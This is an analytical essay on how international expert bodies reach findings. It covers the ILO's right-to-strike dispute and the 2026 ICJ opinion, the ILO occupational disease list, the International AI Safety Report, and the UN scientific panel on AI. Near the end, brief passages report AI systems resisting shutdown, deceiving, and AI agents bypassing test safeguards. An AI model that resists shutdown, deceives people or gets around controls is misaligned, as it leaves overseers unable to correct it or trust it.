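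Keeping the two stages apart is useful because jurists who represent no constituency can find that a law breaches a convention without asking whether the groups that negotiated it will like the result. Delegates can then confront the government in public, backed by the world's unions and employers, which carries more political force than a legal comment. If the delegates wrote the findings, they could trade one away for a concession elsewhere, as they do with the clauses of a treaty. The groups have some influence over who sits on the Committee of Experts, because they hold half the seats on the Governing Body. But they do not approve its report, whereas governments approve an IPCC summary line by line.

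### A right the convention does not mention

Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects freedom of association, and 158 countries have ratified it. Article 3 gives organisations of workers and employers the right to organise their activities and formulate their programmes. Article 10 defines these organisations as ones for "furthering and defending" their members' interests. The convention does not mention strikes.

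The jurists took more than three decades to state firmly that the convention covers strikes. In 1959 they wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1973 they considered a general ban a considerable restriction on what unions could do for their members, and in 1992 they stated that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes". They also developed principles on how far the right to strike extends.

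Other ILO bodies came to the same view, including the Committee on Freedom of Association, which examines complaints about trade union rights. In 1998 the committee called the right to strike an "intrinsic corollary" of the right to organise. Its 18 members come in equal numbers from the government, employer and worker groups of the Governing Body, which suggests that the interpretation was not purely the work of jurists remote from those groups.

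The employers' representatives objected to the jurists' interpretation and to the jurists' authority to give one. They argued that the committee's terms of reference did not cover interpretation, which the ILO Constitution assigns to the International Court of Justice. According to Third World Network, the workers replied that any body supervising a standard has to interpret it.

The workers were right on the narrow point, because nobody can decide whether a ban on strikes restricts a union's "activities" without interpreting that word. The employers had a better case against the detailed principles the jurists had derived from their interpretation. A convention is a bargain between three groups, and employers could reasonably complain if jurists extended it to something the groups had not settled.

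### The breakdown of 2012

Before the Conference committee can discuss countries' cases, its employer and worker members have to agree on which ones to take. In 2012 they could not agree, because the employers called the jurists' comments on strikes "illegitimate" and refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. As a result, the committee discussed no cases of non-compliance that year, not even those unrelated to strikes.

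The employers could do this without winning a vote because the list depended on their agreement. The following year they asked for a caveat in the jurists' reports. It would have said that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved the views in them, and that the views were neither authoritative nor binding on states.

The Conference committee resumed hearing cases, but since 2012 it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87. The jurists could still publish a finding that a country's strike law broke the convention, but the delegates would not repeat it, so it lost much of its practical force.

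Keeping the experts separate from the voting groups therefore protected the text of their findings, but not its use. The text was probably also protected by government support, since a significant majority of the states that had ratified the convention accepted the experts' reading. In 2015 the government members of the Governing Body jointly declared that workers could not fully realise freedom of association without a right to strike. The experts' reading might not have lasted as long if most governments had also opposed it.

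### The question for the Court

In 2015 there was no clear majority for going to court. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, the ILO presented a joint declaration that year which left open whether the convention protects strikes. In July 2023 the leader of the workers' group formally asked for a referral to court, and the Governing Body voted for it that November. The ILO had asked an international court to interpret one of its conventions only once before, in 1932, over night work by women.

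Because the Governing Body can decide by vote, the employers could not block the referral the way a government in the IPCC could have. *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, a statement by the International Organisation of Employers, says that workers and "some" governments voted for the referral, while employers and many governments wanted to settle the matter by negotiation. It also says that employers accept the right to strike but object to the scope the ILO has given it.

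In their original draft, the workers proposed asking the Court whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, and whether the Committee of Experts was competent to say so and to specify the right's limits. The Governing Body removed the second question before the vote. The IOE's statement nevertheless describes the referral as being about whether the experts' guidance was the only legitimate guidance. The employers' main grievance was therefore never put to the Court, which declined to add it.

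Because of the ILO's tripartite structure, the Court allowed six organisations of employers, workers and cooperatives to make submissions. The IOE and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) both argued their case at hearings in October 2025, but only the 14 judges took part in the decision.

### The opinion of 21 May 2026

The Court found, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It began with the text, reasoning that "activities" ordinarily covers any action taken to pursue an objective, and that a strike is one of the main things unions do to defend their members. The judges also considered two 1966 UN human rights treaties that nearly all the convention's parties have joined, one of which expressly protects the right to strike.

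The employers' best historical evidence was the drafting record. When the ILO consulted governments before adopting the convention, the Netherlands replied that the convention should not deal with strikes, and Norway wanted strikes kept strictly separate from the convention's subject. But most governments addressed only strikes by public officials, because that was all the ILO had asked about. The Court found the record inconclusive.

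Some participants argued that drafting records deserve special weight in the ILO because they show what the three groups discussed. The Court also rejected this argument. Gupta's *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?* (2026) criticises how the Court dealt with the claim that the ILO has its own rules of interpretation.

Before reaching its answer, the Court reviewed what the Committee of Experts and the ILO's other supervisory bodies had written about strikes since the 1950s. It found that these statements could not by themselves prove that states agreed on the convention's meaning, and that some states had openly disagreed. The Court decided how much weight the statements deserved only after it had reached its answer. It held that it may give "great weight" to the supervisory bodies' views but is "in no way obliged" to follow them, and it treated those views as a supplementary aid that confirmed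 its own reading. The experts gained considerable standing from this, but the ruling does not depend on their views.

The judges disagreed about how much weight the experts deserved. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) summarises their opinions. Peter Tomka, one of the four dissenters, thought that the supervisory bodies had not interpreted the treaty rigorously and that states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" their position. He also thought that the majority had indirectly answered the deleted question about the experts' authority. Xue Hanqin, another dissenter, called the opinion an exercise in human rights advocacy.

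Dalveer Bhandari voted with the majority but preferred to give the ILO bodies' views "due weight", judged case by case, rather than "great weight". He reasoned that "great weight" came from cases about human rights committees, whose authority is closer to a court's, whereas the ILO's bodies work within a system where groups are represented. That objection fits the Committee on Freedom of Association better than the Committee of Experts, whose jurists do not represent any group.

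Tomka's point about the deleted question is serious. A court that gives great weight to a committee's readings has accepted that the committee may produce them, but it has not said that states must follow them. The employers had also objected to treating the readings as binding.

### What the opinion left open

The day after the opinion, ITUC (2026) welcomed it as restoring "legal certainty and credibility" to the ILO's system of standards. But the Court expressly declined to determine the content, scope or conditions of use of the right to strike, which leaves largely unchanged the employers' position before the case, that negotiation should define the right's scope. A government that requires long notice before a strike, or bans strikes in hospitals, cannot tell from the opinion whether its law is acceptable.

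Commentators differ on whether the dispute is over. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, says that the opinion resolves the ILO's deadlock, but wanted its reasoning based more firmly on the consent of states. Völkerrechtsblog expects the argument over the experts' authority to continue. The second view seems more likely, because advisory opinions are not legally binding and nothing in this one obliges the employers to agree to a list of cases. The opinion does make it much harder for the employers to say that the convention contains no right to strike. Third World Network reported in May that the Governing Body would consider the opinion, and any follow-up, in November 2026.

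### The list of occupational diseases

Besides the legal question of the right to strike, the ILO's groups have dealt with the scientific question of which diseases work can cause. The ILO keeps a list of these diseases to help countries prevent and record them and, where national law provides for it, compensate the people who have them. Listing a disease can affect compensation because many countries presume that a listed disease came from the job, while a worker with an unlisted disease may have to prove it.

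Meetings of specialists revise the ILO's list of occupational diseases, and the Governing Body approves the result. The Committee of Experts has no role in this process. The ILO's *List of occupational diseases (revised 2010)* (2010) reproduces the reports of the two meetings that produced the current version.

Thirty experts met in Geneva in December 2005. The ILO had appointed them, consulting governments, the employers' group and the workers' group on ten each. It told them they served in a personal capacity and represented no one. They agreed on most diseases, sometimes because of evidence from an observer. For example, when an employer expert doubted that formaldehyde caused cancer, a representative of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, replied that there was a clear consensus that it did, and the employers accepted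 this.

The meeting failed over how to treat diseases that were not on the list. Government and worker experts wanted each section to end with an open item, so that a country could recognise any other disease if someone established a link with work. The employers wanted to replace these items with four general criteria at the top of the list, including scientific evidence of a clearly defined pattern of disease after exposure, and refused to endorse anything without those criteria.

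A worker expert asked whether a majority could decide. The ILO's legal adviser answered that expert meetings had no voting rules and that it was too late to create them. Without consensus, the old list would remain in force. The meeting ended with two lists, which named the same diseases.

The ILO then negotiated with the groups between 2007 and 2009. They agreed to keep the open items but require a "direct link", established scientifically or by methods suited to national conditions. The employers' criteria stayed out of the list, but the experts would use them to decide what to include. According to a footnote, users should take the degree and type of exposure into account.

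When 21 experts met in October 2009, seven from each side, they adopted the agreed items as a block and spent their time on the few that were still in dispute:

| Disputed item | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde as a cause of cancer | On both lists | Off |
| Malaria | On both lists | Off |
| Diseases caused by radiofrequency radiation | On both lists | Off |
| Crystalline silica as a cause of cancer | Off, no agreement | Off, no agreement |
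| Carpal tunnel syndrome | On, without conditions | On, for specified kinds of work |
| Hepatitis B and C viruses as causes of cancer | On both lists | On |

The Governing Body approved the new list in March 2010. It improved on the 2002 list and specifically included mental disorders for the first time. Some of the omissions also had a scientific basis. The World Health Organization's representative said that researchers had found only heating effects from radiofrequency radiation within the recommended limits. It was hard to tell whether a worker in an affected region had caught malaria on the job, and the government experts were divided.

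The employers' position on formaldehyde is harder to defend. Their own list had included it in 2005, and the evidence had not weakened since. IARC's representative told the 2009 meeting that an evaluation completed the day before had again classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. The evidence was strong for cancer of the upper throat and moderate for leukaemia. An employer expert said they could not respond to an oral report of a study that had just ended.

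The employers also argued that IARC identifies hazards (whether a substance *can* cause cancer) but does not estimate the risk at a given exposure. The distinction is fair, but it applies equally to benzene and wood dust, which stayed on the list, and the new footnote already dealt with exposure.

The dispute over silica was more openly about money. In 2005 the employers, fearing a large number of compensation claims, would accept silica as a cause of lung cancer only in workers who already had silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. IARC's representative said that the cancer could occur without silicosis, and in 2009 a Russian government expert cited research supporting this. The employers said that the issue was "not only medical" and kept their condition.

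Requiring consensus favoured whichever group wanted no change. The employers could keep a disease off the list just by withholding their consent. Similarly, the workers failed to rename "mental and behavioural disorders" because the old name remained unless both sides agreed to change it.

The experts served in a personal capacity, but this did not make them independent of the groups that had helped to choose them. Both reports mostly attribute positions to "the Employer experts" or "the Worker experts" as blocs. However, the experts did not always follow their interests. The employer experts in 2005 included the chief medical officer of an aluminium company, and that meeting accepted lung diseases caused by aluminium.

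The two disputes ended differently partly because of who wrote the text. The employers did not help write the jurists' reports, so they could not remove the right to strike from them. In the disease meetings, the same people weighed the evidence and negotiated the result, so an objection could take a carcinogen off the list itself. A country can still recognise cancers caused by formaldehyde under the open item, but the ILO's list no longer names them.

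### Why a court cannot settle a scientific dispute

The ILO could end its argument over the meaning of Convention No. 87 because its members had agreed, in its Constitution, who would interpret conventions. The competent court's decision determines, in part, what a treaty means. Judges could also read the studies and hear witnesses on whether formaldehyde causes leukaemia, but the answer does not depend on anyone's authority. Their ruling would add no evidence, and new research could contradict it a year later.

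The closest thing to a court in the disease meetings was IARC, an outside body that evaluates carcinogens. The employers accepted its classification as sufficient in 2005 but not in 2009, when they said its criteria differed from the meeting's. Nobody had agreed beforehand that IARC's classification would be decisive. A scientific panel on AI could choose an outside body in advance to settle such disputes, but it might struggle to find one that knew more than its own members, and the evidence on a new system may be too thin for any outside body to decide.

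Courts are also slow. The International Court of Justice took two and a half years to answer one question. In that time, a panel that reports annually would have published at least two reports. A court could reasonably rule on whether a panel had followed its own procedures, but the scientists would still have to judge the evidence.

Scientists writing an assessment can report that the evidence is divided, explain why, and leave the question open until there is better research. The Court did not have that option when it was asked whether a convention protects strikes. The judges had to answer yes or no, and the four who disagreed could only write dissents.

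## How does the International AI Safety Report handle government comments and fast-moving evidence?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest working example of an assessment that governments can advise on but not overrule. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks. Governments nominate people to comment on the drafts, and the chair decides what to do with the comments. The writers also must rely on evidence that can go out of date within weeks, much of which has not been reviewed by a journal.

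### Who writes it and who comments

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the scope, the writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The UK government said in a press release that the IPCC's practice had helped inspire the guiding principles. But the rules have no equivalent of the session where governments approve an IPCC summary.

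Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. It helps recruit writers, collects comments and coordinates the edits.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one representative. Some nominees are officials and others are researchers. A government can also nominate somebody from a company, as Japan did with Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

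The panel meets at least twice while the writers prepare an edition. Its members advised on the scope of the first edition. They comment on drafts and see a near-final version. The chair and secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees may have the objection noted in the report.

| Matter | Government in the IPCC | Panel member in the AI Safety Report |
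|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides, with other governments | Advises the chair |
| Choice of writers | Nominates, but scientists select | No formal role |
| Drafts | Comments in writing | Comments at meetings and on a near-final version |
| Wording of the summary | Can block any line | Cannot block anything |
| Unresolved objection | Footnote or minutes | Footnote or appendix |

These rules applied to the first two publications, but the 2026 edition worked in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues say that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and that the writers used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. Companies and civil society groups also commented on the draft, but had no more power over it than the panel did.

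This arrangement gives a lot of power to one person chosen by one government. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, object that Britain set the procedures on its own and that most of the countries involved were wealthy. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if the panel accepted rules that Britain had already written. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments elect the scientists who lead an assessment, and those scientists share authority with hundreds of authors.

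Outsiders also can't see what governments asked for. The IPCC publishes its review comments and the replies to them, but the 2024 rules do not require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies. Bengio credited the panel's comments with having "broadened and strengthened" the interim report, so the UK government's statement that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content is too strong. Publishing the comments would let readers judge how much they changed the report, without giving the panel any more power.

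The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel for the January 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, which still came out in time for the summit it was meant to inform. The US government therefore no longer has a representative who can comment on findings about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are all based there. American researchers did help write the 2026 edition, though, and all three companies reviewed the draft.

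### How the report records disagreement

A panel member used the right to dissent in the first publication, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which had an appendix called "Differing views". The Irish representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. The two full reports since then have no separate section for dissents.

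Ireland's objection delayed nobody and did not require the writers to negotiate. In the IPCC, a government that insists on an objection can get a sentence changed or deleted, so it has more reason to persist. But readers will find a complaint about tone hard to use, because it does not identify a finding or offer evidence against it. A panel that adopts this right could reasonably ask dissenters to do both.

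Most of the disagreement in the report is among researchers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that economists disagree about how much AI will affect jobs. Some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. The writers could include both forecasts, and separate them from what researchers had observed, without asking governments whether they preferred one.

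This is honest, but it gives a minister little idea which economists are more likely to be right. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the writing group, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report gathers evidence but does not form a consensus. He doesn't think it should try, because the current task already takes more than a hundred people many months. Bengio's team has instead added forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The scenarios help a ministry see what it might have to prepare for, even when experts disagree.

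### How quickly a finding goes out of date

The team has published two full reports, one interim version and two shorter updates. The dates below come partly from the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), and from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

| Publication | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
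| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards, with 75 experts contributing |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | The same subjects in more depth, with 96 experts contributing |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | A full revision with a narrower scope and more than 100 experts |

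That makes five publications in 21 months. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues.

Even an annual report can be out of date when it appears. Work on the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note before publication, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written.

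Bengio could add the note because he did not need anyone's approval. The IPCC does not revise a published volume to include new research. That rule makes sense for climate science, where one more month of results rarely changes the main findings. An AI assessment needs a quick way to warn readers that part of it is out of date, even if there is no time to revise the text.

The chair's note was also limited by a lack of evidence. OpenAI had announced o3's scores, but the public knew nothing about how the model performed in real use, so Bengio could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

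Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they started the key updates because of the pace of change. But the first update came eight and a half months after the first full report, and the next two publications followed within 16 weeks. A minister who needed current evidence in the summer of 2025 would have had only the January report. Shorter updates at regular intervals, or whenever an important result appears, would probably be more useful than several close together.

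Working quickly leaves less time to catch mistakes or hear from small ministries. Less than eight weeks passed between the end of writing and the publication of the first full report, while IPCC governments get at least that long just to comment on the last draft of a summary. But a mistake in an annual report can be corrected within a year, whereas an error of judgement in an IPCC volume may have to wait for the next assessment. The case for long review is therefore weaker when the evidence will soon be obsolete, though it remains strong for basic matters such as whether a test measures what its designers say it does.

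### Preprints and company documents

Many important AI results first appear in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) or in documents from the companies that built the systems. An AI panel that cited only peer-reviewed work would miss much of the latest evidence.

The IPCC also accepts work that no journal has reviewed. In Annex 2 of its procedures, it gives priority to peer-reviewed literature but recognises that reports from governments, industry and research institutions can provide crucial information. The chapter team must check the quality and validity of each source before using it, and the review editors help ensure that teams apply the rules consistently. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are never acceptable.

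The IPCC can use a source that is not publicly or commercially available, but the authors must send a copy to the working group's support staff. The co-chairs give the copy to any reviewer who asks, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody reports an error.

The AI Safety Report leaves more to its writers' judgement. The 2024 rules accept that some sources will not be peer-reviewed, but require them to be of high quality. The 2025 edition lists six signs of quality:

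- an original contribution to the field
- thorough and accurate use of earlier research
- discussion in good faith of possible objections
- a clear account of the methods and why the researchers chose them
- openness about the limits of those methods
- influence in the scientific community.

The first five are sensible questions to ask of any paper. Influence is a less reliable guide, because a week-old preprint has had no time to gain any, and a paper from a famous company may be influential because of who published it.

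Outside specialists then review early drafts. After that, the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups see a combined version. Reviewers can challenge a weak source, but the rules do not say that they may obtain the documents behind it.

The writers also mark industry sources with an asterisk. In the 2026 edition, the asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the paper or that more than half of its authors work for one. In that edition's opening table of AI systems, 31 of the 39 sources have an asterisk, because the table lists products and companies are the natural source for what they sell. The marking has gaps. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

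Readers can see from an asterisk who had an interest in a result, but not whether the result is right. Peer review would not fully solve this either, since a journal's reviewers usually can't rerun a company's tests on a model they can't access.

The IPCC puts more weight on peer review than the AI Safety Report does, but it has a procedure for using unpublished sources. The AI Safety Report cites preprints freely, but Pouget and colleagues point out that its first edition had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. An AI panel could combine the two approaches by accepting preprints, labelling company sources, and requiring that reviewers can see every source it relies on. It would have to be less strict about blogs, because AI companies often announce results there first. The panel could cite a company's blog post as evidence that the company made a claim.

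### Should there be two assessments?

In August 2024, before UN member states had committed to a scientific panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Many countries care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about the risks of the most advanced systems, so a report needs a broad scope to win their support. But a broad report takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Involving officials would help the report win acceptance but slow it down.

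They therefore proposed two separate assessments. The UN would run one, modelled on the IPCC, in which governments and scientists would cover a wide range of benefits and risks over several years. Independent scientists would publish the other at least once a year. It would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse its scope. The UN could draw on the annual report, but neither body would have to wait for the other or match its findings.

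The proposal came partly from people with a stake in the existing report. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's authors, was in its writing group, and Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, is listed in the secretariat of the 2025 edition. They did acknowledge its weaknesses, and recommended moving it to a permanent international home. They considered three:

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
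|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Close to current research and to companies | Few members, mostly wealthy and friendly to one another |
| OECD | Long record of annual expert reports | Hard to include China as an equal |
| International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies | Independent and open to all regions | Uncertain funding |

Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term host. None has taken over, and the UK AI Security Institute was still sharing the work with Mila for the 2026 edition.

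The UN then made its own panel independent of governments. Oweke adds in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wanted UN staff to provide administrative and logistical support but stay out of the content. Scientists now lead two assessments, but the slower one in which governments would take part does not exist.

Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might produce less information about AI's risks and also fail to win over governments. The first has not happened so far. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the General Assembly created it. In Xinhua's account of the release, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, warned of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. In September the panel warned that AI agents had breached safeguards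 during a security test involving the company Hugging Face, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The UN can evidently move quickly when governments do not have to approve the text. Nobody has tried a process with deep government involvement for AI, so the prediction that one would be slow remains untested.

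Dividing the subject has worked better. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN panel. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. Some overlap remains. For example, both bodies warn that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

Bengio's position in both makes coordination easier but makes them less independent of each other. If they reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government could attribute it to their shared chair. Their agreement would be more persuasive if they had different leaders, even if many of the same researchers contributed to both.

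Whether AI also needs the slower, political assessment depends on how valuable governments' approval is. Their approval has given IPCC summaries weight in climate talks, but a political assessment of AI could face the same delays as the IPCC. Those delays would do less damage if a separate scientific report still came out every year, which is probably the best argument for having both.

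## How is the UN's scientific panel on AI built?

The UN AI panel has 40 members, who write its reports and publish them without asking any government for approval. The General Assembly created it with a resolution of twelve paragraphs, only three of which deal with the panel alone. The IPCC has detailed written procedures for choosing authors, reviewing drafts and handling disagreement, but the AI panel's members have to work out most of their own procedures while producing a report every year.

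### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, directs the panel to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must publish one summary report a year that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. It may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Military uses of AI are outside its mandate.

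| Subject | What the resolution requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 people, for three years, in a personal capacity | Whether they may serve again, and who replaces one who leaves |
| Eligibility | At most two of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees | Any cap on members from industry |
| Interests | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and members keep doing so | Whether the public sees the disclosures, and who decides that a member must step aside |
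| Leadership | Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs | How long they serve |
| Method | Working groups if needed, and informal consultation with outside experts | How members draft, who reviews the text, and what happens when they disagree |
| Governments | Up to two sessions a year with the General Assembly, and a presentation at the Global Dialogue | Whether the panel has to respond to what governments tell it |
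| Money | Voluntary contributions, which must be public | Who may give, and on what conditions |

The affiliation limit allows at most two members from any one company or university, but it doesn't restrict how many come from the same industry. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company.

Members also have the UN status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else. Such promises don't guarantee independence. The ILO's experts on occupational diseases also served in a personal capacity, but they still argued as blocs because employers and workers had helped to choose them. The UN panel is less exposed to this problem because individuals could apply as well as government nominees, and no member holds a seat on behalf of a group.

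The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. It alternates between Geneva and New York. The Dialogue has its own co-chairs, who write a summary of each meeting.

The resolution prevents governments from changing the panel's reports but leaves them considerable power over the panel itself. Governments appoint its members, and some of them pay for its work. In September 2027, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the panel, and may also decide whether the panel continues. Members will then be about 19 months into terms that run until February 2029. If they expect a vote on the panel's survival, they may hesitate to offend a majority of states.

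### Why governments disagreed about a channel of their own

Negotiators revised the zero draft of 19 March 2025 at least four times. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August without a vote.

The rules on choosing members and on outside participation changed between drafts. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, the first revision proposed an independent committee to help oversee the choice of members and opened the whole Global Dialogue to people outside government. The second revision gave states more control over appointments and confined outsiders to a single segment of the Dialogue. The final text falls between the two. The UN Secretary-General draws up the list of members and the Assembly appoints them, with no independent committee. Outsiders can take part in the Dialogue's plenary, but governments also have a separate high-level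 segment.

The restriction to non-military AI grew tighter. The third revision, which the UN (2025) circulated in June, applied it to the resolution. By July, the fourth revision applied it to all activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

The hardest question was whether governments should have any standing link to the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls that they wanted a greater role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. Developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which a government might influence the panel.

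The developing countries had reason to want one. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and most other governments cannot test those models themselves. A panel of AI experts will tend to ask the questions that AI researchers already work on, and most of that research takes place in rich countries. A government with no large AI laboratory in its country has few other ways to get its questions onto the agenda. Oweke adds that governments accept such institutions more readily when the institutions seem to respond to national priorities.

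The opponents could point to how some states wanted to use such a link. Iran said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that China had worked with developing countries in the talks on the Global Digital Compact to promote state-centred governance and non-interference.

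The IPCC's disputes over its timetable and budget show that administrative guidance can also be more powerful than it sounds. But a few governments could prolong those disputes only because the IPCC needs consensus. The General Assembly can vote, so a single state would have found it much harder to block a channel that ran through the Assembly. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), responding to the zero draft, suggested letting an advisory council amend and approve reports by a two-thirds majority, but the final text contains no such council.

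Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. According to Oweke, they preferred to draw on a working group of many UN bodies for the secretariat and did not want to give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The resolution mentions the working group and does not name ODET, but ODET coordinates the secretariat.

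Oweke calls the resulting resolution vague and says governments adopted it "out of political expediency". The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both set the rules and apply them, whereas in the IPCC the plenary sets the rules and the Bureau applies them.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The call for candidates was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, ODET and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates independently. He announced the list on 4 February 2026, and the members' terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

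The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows, and eight members come from African countries. The spread is much wider than in the IPCC. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the authors who drafted recent IPCC summaries, but only five of the UN panel's members.

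The Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The American representative, Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. The United States preferred to work with "like-minded nations".

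The first objection does not fit this panel well, since the panel has no authority over AI and cannot set or recommend rules. A government could still worry that authoritarian states would influence the findings, but the two members from China have no more votes than the two from the United States. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The selection criteria were public, but the UN narrowed 2,600 names to 40 internally and gave the Assembly a finished list.

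China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". One speaker urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* covers the debate.

If the Assembly had needed consensus, as the IPCC does, the American objection alone could have left the panel without members.

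### Seventeen weeks to a first report

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* quotes Guterres telling the members that they represented "something the world has never seen before".

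The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to produce its preliminary report by July, when the first Global Dialogue would meet in Geneva. It published the report on 1 July, 17 weeks after the panel's first meeting. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The IPCC normally spends more than 17 weeks on review alone.

Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office helped the panel, and three people from the UN University supported the editing and drafting. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to their university on administration, which is meant to protect the panel's independence. The UN's *FAQ* defines the secretariat's role as providing logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". This role is broader than the purely administrative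 one Oweke says governments had in mind, although the panel decides whether to ask for substantive support.

The panel doesn't describe any outside review of its report. Its account of how it prepared the report covers only its own meetings and presents wider consultation with external experts as a later step. The list of 386 references also shows signs of haste. A 2023 experiment on writing and productivity appears twice, and a study of machine translation in healthcare three times. These duplicates don't make any finding wrong, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

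The panel's findings cover both benefits and risks. More than three million researchers use the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold has predicted, and health workers in poor areas use tools adapted to local languages. One risk is that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

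Governments might have removed this last comparison in an IPCC-style approval session, as they removed the emissions figures by income group in 2014. The UN panel could publish it because no government had to agree to it.

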